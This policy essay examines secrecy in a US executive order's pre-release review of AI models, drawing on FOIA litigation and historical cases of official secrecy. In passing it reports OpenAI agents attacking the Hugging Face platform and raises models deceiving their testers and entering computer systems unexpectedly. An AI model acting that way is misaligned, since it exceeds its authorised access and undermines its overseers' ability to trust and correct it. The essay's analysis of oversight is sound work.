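People who read a clear description of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. A vague message didn't raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Officials who stay vague to keep public support may therefore lose trust and gain nothing, while officials who are open will see some people refuse right away.

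People can also cope with uncertainty better than officials tend to assume. In five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC's news website, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that trust fell only slightly when a figure came with a numerical range, and fell more when it came with a vague verbal warning that it was uncertain. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up came with a range, the format that reduced trust less.

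These results apply only partly to AI. A person can refuse a vaccine but can't opt out of a transformative AI system, so lower acceptance would show up as protests or votes for stricter rules. Some officials would see that as a drawback, while supporters of early disclosure see it as the purpose of disclosing. The participants also read a single message from a health authority that had no product to sell. An announcement about AI would come from a government trying to win a race and would concern a company trying to raise money, and people would hear rival accounts for months.

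During Britain's mad cow disease epidemic, ministers told the public for years that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers hadn't lied. It found that they had believed the risk was remote and had wanted to prevent an overreaction. But it called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because the public felt betrayed after the 1996 announcement and trusted later official statements about risk less.

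## Whether secret review can be held to account

The inquiry into mad cow disease could judge what British ministers had told the public because it had their papers. In the United States, only officials and a handful of companies have seen the rules for reviewing new AI models before release. Everyone else has to rely on the order that created the system, a list of documents that officials refuse to release, and remarks to reporters.

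### What the order sets up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is published in the Federal Register, but the benchmark it calls for is classified. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to produce the benchmark, which measures how good AI models are at cyber operations, and a voluntary framework. The director of the NSA decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the agency that defends civilian government networks. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so its director is judging models that the agency might want to use.

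Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can then give officials the model for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" gets it, and help the officials choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days because the partners get the model first.

Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to tell Congress or the public anything. It also doesn't give anyone a right to challenge a decision in court.

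The order is poorly suited to transformative systems. A model that could run most of a company's research but was mediocre at hacking might never count as covered. If a company kept such a model for its own use, there would also be no release for officials to prepare for. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, warns that major developers could decline to take part and that the review could be too short to find the risks. Federal computers holding sensitive details about models would also attract thieves.

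### A rulebook for insiders

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, and briefed companies on it the next day. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), an official said that the document being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that nobody clearly defined "state-of-the-art". Officials left out open-weight models but told companies they might add them later, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* points out that companies that missed the briefing might not volunteer for a review whose rules they don't know.

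People with opposing views on regulation disliked the secrecy. Public Citizen, which generally wants stricter rules for business, and the R Street Institute, which generally wants fewer rules, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Neil Chilson, who later defended Trump's new name for AI, told Mitchell that officials had no good reason to hide how the programme works.

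Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman mentioned it in an interview. He called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot check the results.

The order also led the White House to launch GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws and patches, in July. Protect Democracy complained that officials had not named any participating company or any law authorising it.

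### Thirty records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued them on 1 September. It wanted the unclassified rules, the names of the participants and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. It asked for the records quickly because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release could be reviewed under rules that nobody outside has seen. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would require the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of that month.

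The science office soon sent 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request to four subjects: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

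The government replied on 30 October, withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its accompanying index. The numbers in the last column refer to exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

| Records withheld | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
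|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security secrets. Exemption 3 protects information that another law, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, keeps confidential. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president.

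According to the index, officials were already approving partners on 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework that set the rules. The only record they cited on the programmes' legal authority was a draft order from nine days before Trump signed the final one. They listed no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

### The government's reasons

Some of these claims are strong. The government derived the partners' names from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence, and companies might stop supplying them if competitors could get copies. A spy could also use the names to work out whose network to break into to reach a restricted model. Officials need to be able to discuss a draft order with their lawyers in private. Defenders of the secrecy also told Mitchell that the framework was still evolving and that a company might waste money preparing for a version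 officials were about to change.

The case for withholding the framework itself is much weaker. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, and in August the White House described the framework as unclassified. US rules let an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision, so withholding the framework may be lawful. But then either the framework was classified after the public asked to see it, or the White House's description in August was wrong.

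The other grounds for withholding the framework have problems too. The 2015 Act protects cyber threat information that companies share, but officials wrote this document to explain their own procedure. Courts have long held that an agency can't use the deliberative process privilege to withhold rules it has adopted and applies. The government could answer that a voluntary framework isn't a rule, or that the document records advice to the president. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions.

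A judge can read withheld records privately before deciding, and the framework is only seven pages long. Judges haven't always wanted to look.

### The crash report in *Reynolds*

In October 1948 an American B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine men died. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal the secret mission and equipment.

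Two lower courts sided with the widows because the government wouldn't show the report even to the judge. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed those decisions six to three without reading the report. The justices ruled that if a court is satisfied there is a reasonable danger to national security, it shouldn't insist on seeing the evidence, even in private. The case is the basis of the modern state secrets privilege, which later governments have used to block lawsuits about wiretapping and torture.

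In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found the declassified report through a website that sold such documents. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own instructions required. It gave no technical details of the secret equipment. The families went back to court, but an appeals court rejected their fraud claim in 2005. The court thought the Air Force could have honestly believed in 1953 that an account of the bomber's workings would help the Soviet Union. Even on that generous reading, the secrecy hid evidence of negligence from the people the negligence had harmed, and the judges who allowed it hadn't read the report.

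Congress has given judges more power over requests like Protect Democracy's. In 1973 the Supreme Court decided that judges couldn't question an agency's decision to classify a record under the Freedom of Information Act. The following year Congress amended the Act, over President Ford's veto, to let judges inspect classified records and overrule the classification, though they still usually defer to the agency.

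### How often the stamp is wrong

Officials who have worked with classified documents often say that too many are secret. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read shouldn't have been classified. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication, and that officials mostly classify things to avoid embarrassment.

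These are impressions, but the government has also measured the problem. In 2006 its Information Security Oversight Office checked 1,353 records that agencies had pulled from the open shelves of the National Archives. It judged that most qualified for secrecy, but that 24% clearly didn't and another 12% were doubtful. These were old documents that agencies had already released once, so the error rate for new AI documents could be higher or lower. Still, trained staff were clearly wrong about nearly one record in four, which gives a judge good reason to read seven pages before accepting the government's word for them.

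### Two testing centres

Outside testers can check a model without seeing the rules for reviewing it, if they can publish. The American testing centre, now called CAISSI, used to do so. In late 2024, under an earlier name, it and the British institute jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their methods and results. The instruction to stop in June 2026 therefore ended an established practice.

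N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, describes how weak the centre has become. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April, dismissed him within days, and lost his replacement a few months later. The head of its parent institute is also its acting director. Two former officials said a White House office had recently asked the staff to report to it informally.

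Some critics fear the White House could now soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to notice any softening while the centre published nothing. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

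UK AISI published the results of Mythos Preview's simulated cyberattacks in April, while Anthropic was still limiting who could use the model. The British institute also depends on developers for access and chooses what to publish. But it has shown that a government can describe a dangerous capability without giving it to anyone, which weakens the case for the US government to publish nothing.

Private companies have sometimes disclosed more than the American government. OpenAI's models attacked the Hugging Face platform between 9 and 13 July. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. Protect Democracy argues that neither the evaluators nor the companies can tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure. If evaluators knew, they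 could work on whatever the government had missed.

### Promises from the companies

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called morally binding. iDNES.cz (2026) lists the commitments: controls that track what models can do, an internal team to run those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee to oversee the team. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

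Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its team and hire its auditor by 31 December. By then, each is also to announce a process for keeping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board aims to meet by that date to review compliance.

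These dates improve on a general promise because they give reporters something to check. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and none of the announced milestones requires an auditor's findings to be public. If an auditor finds a serious fault in an unreleased model, the public might learn only that the company has an auditor.

The White House's statement on the meeting also told the public that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be true, and independent cryptographers could check it if the companies published the discoveries, or let a few outsiders examine any that were too dangerous to publish.

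In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton's agencies know how to protect secrets and study foreign rivals, and he can probably get parts of the government to share what they know. But an intelligence chief normally reports to the president and a few cleared legislators, so he has little experience explaining risks to hospitals or voters. Trump has also asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks, according to N+.

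In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, the U.S. Congress gave the deputy defence secretary until 31 January 2027 to send its defence committees the findings of a group studying the future of AI. The report may have a secret annex, but the Pentagon must publish the rest. Congress could apply the same rule to the Super Intelligence Force or the review framework.

### What the new Congress can demand

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to them. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions.

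The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't apply to Congress, so a committee could subpoena the seven-page framework. The president could still claim executive privilege, and the courts are slow to settle such disputes. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and didn't hear from him until June 2021. A committee might get answers faster by questioning the companies that attended the August briefing, since they have seen the framework and can't claim executive privilege themselves.

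Congress could also legislate. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, which would address the kind of model that Executive Order 14409 is most likely to miss. But the Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, which means at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if everyone voted.

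Congress can refuse to fund a programme until officials explain it. GOLD EAGLE also relies on temporary legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and a senior official admitted at its launch that the programme would be "fundamentally challenged" if they were not renewed. Congress could agree to renew them only if the programme's terms are published.

### The hydrogen bomb

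Legislators who know about a secret project don't necessarily restrain the people running it. In October 1949, a month after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. The eight who attended, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, all advised against a crash programme. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The advisers also asked the government to declassify enough about the bomb to state its policy publicly.

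Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy, knew about the debate and pressed Truman to build the bomb. Another member, Edwin Johnson, was arguing for more secrecy on television on 1 November when he revealed that American scientists were working on a far more powerful weapon. In response, Truman demanded that officials stop the leaks.

On 31 January 1950, Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice on the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal had signed their recommendation to go ahead, but he explained his doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and approved the work. He announced the decision that day, but the advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s.

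The secret review included serious dissent from people who understood the weapon, which many public debates lack. But outsiders couldn't use or answer the dissenters' arguments. Polls soon afterwards found that most Americans supported building the bomb, so an open debate might well have ended the same way. It would at least have let voters and other scientists consider Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge before the president ruled it out.

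### A secret reading of a public law

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the FBI obtain business records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the government used this law, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, to collect the phone records of most Americans, which showed who called whom, when and for how long. It argued that the whole collection was relevant because investigators might find a terrorist's calls somewhere in it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only from the government, agreed.

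By August 2013, the court's judges had been renewing the programme for seven years, and according to the government, 14 of them had approved it 34 times. The court did not write a full explanation of why Section 215 permitted the programme until that month, after newspapers had exposed it.

Members of the intelligence committees knew about the NSA's programme to collect data on millions of Americans but couldn't describe it in public. Senator Ron Wyden warned in May 2011 that when Americans learned how their government had interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Congress renewed the law that month. The Justice Department had prepared a paper about the programme for all members to read, but the House intelligence committee didn't pass it on to the rest of the House. In March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Wyden at a public hearing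 that the NSA didn't knowingly collect such data. Three months later *The Guardian* published a secret court order, leaked by Edward Snowden, showing that it did.

Outside review worked quickly after that. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members could read the classified files, reported in January 2014 that it couldn't identify a single threat to the United States for which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended it within weeks. Officials had kept their interpretation of the law secret for seven years, although they could have disclosed it without naming any suspects.

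Executive Order 14409 leaves room for the same mistake. Its text is public, but officials interpret it in a framework that few people have read. They also haven't said which law authorises it, and keeping that secret mainly protects them from anyone who might dispute their legal authority.

### A fault corrected in secret

The same secret court handled another NSA programme much better. Under a 2008 law, the agency could collect the messages of foreigners abroad from the cables that carry internet traffic. In May 2011 the government told the court that the agency's equipment sometimes picked up bundles of messages, including some between people inside the United States, whom the law didn't allow the agency to target.

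Judge John Bates wanted to know how many purely domestic messages the NSA was collecting. The agency examined a sample of about 50,000 items by hand, and from the results he estimated that it could be collecting up to 56,000 such messages a year. In October he ruled that the agency's handling of these bundles violated both the law and the Constitution, and gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop collecting them. The NSA began to separate the riskiest bundles from the rest, limited who could use them and shortened the time it kept them. Bates approved the new rules in November. The agency later deleted what it had collected from the cables under the old rules.

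This happened without a leak. Bates could demand measurements instead of assurances, set a deadline and shut down part of the programme, while the NSA went on collecting foreign messages. But he learned of the fault only because the government reported it. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that it had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. The public couldn't read his ruling until August 2013. The repair wasn't permanent. In 2016 the government reported that analysts had been breaking the rules for searching this material, and in 2017 the NSA gave up one type of collection.

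A reviewer of AI models with Bates's powers could make a developer measure how often a model deceived its testers, and block the model's use until the developer had fixed the fault. The auditors under the White House accord have no such power, and a developer can decline to join the voluntary framework. The Commerce Department can stop a model, as it did in June, but it does not have to explain its decision to an independent judge first.
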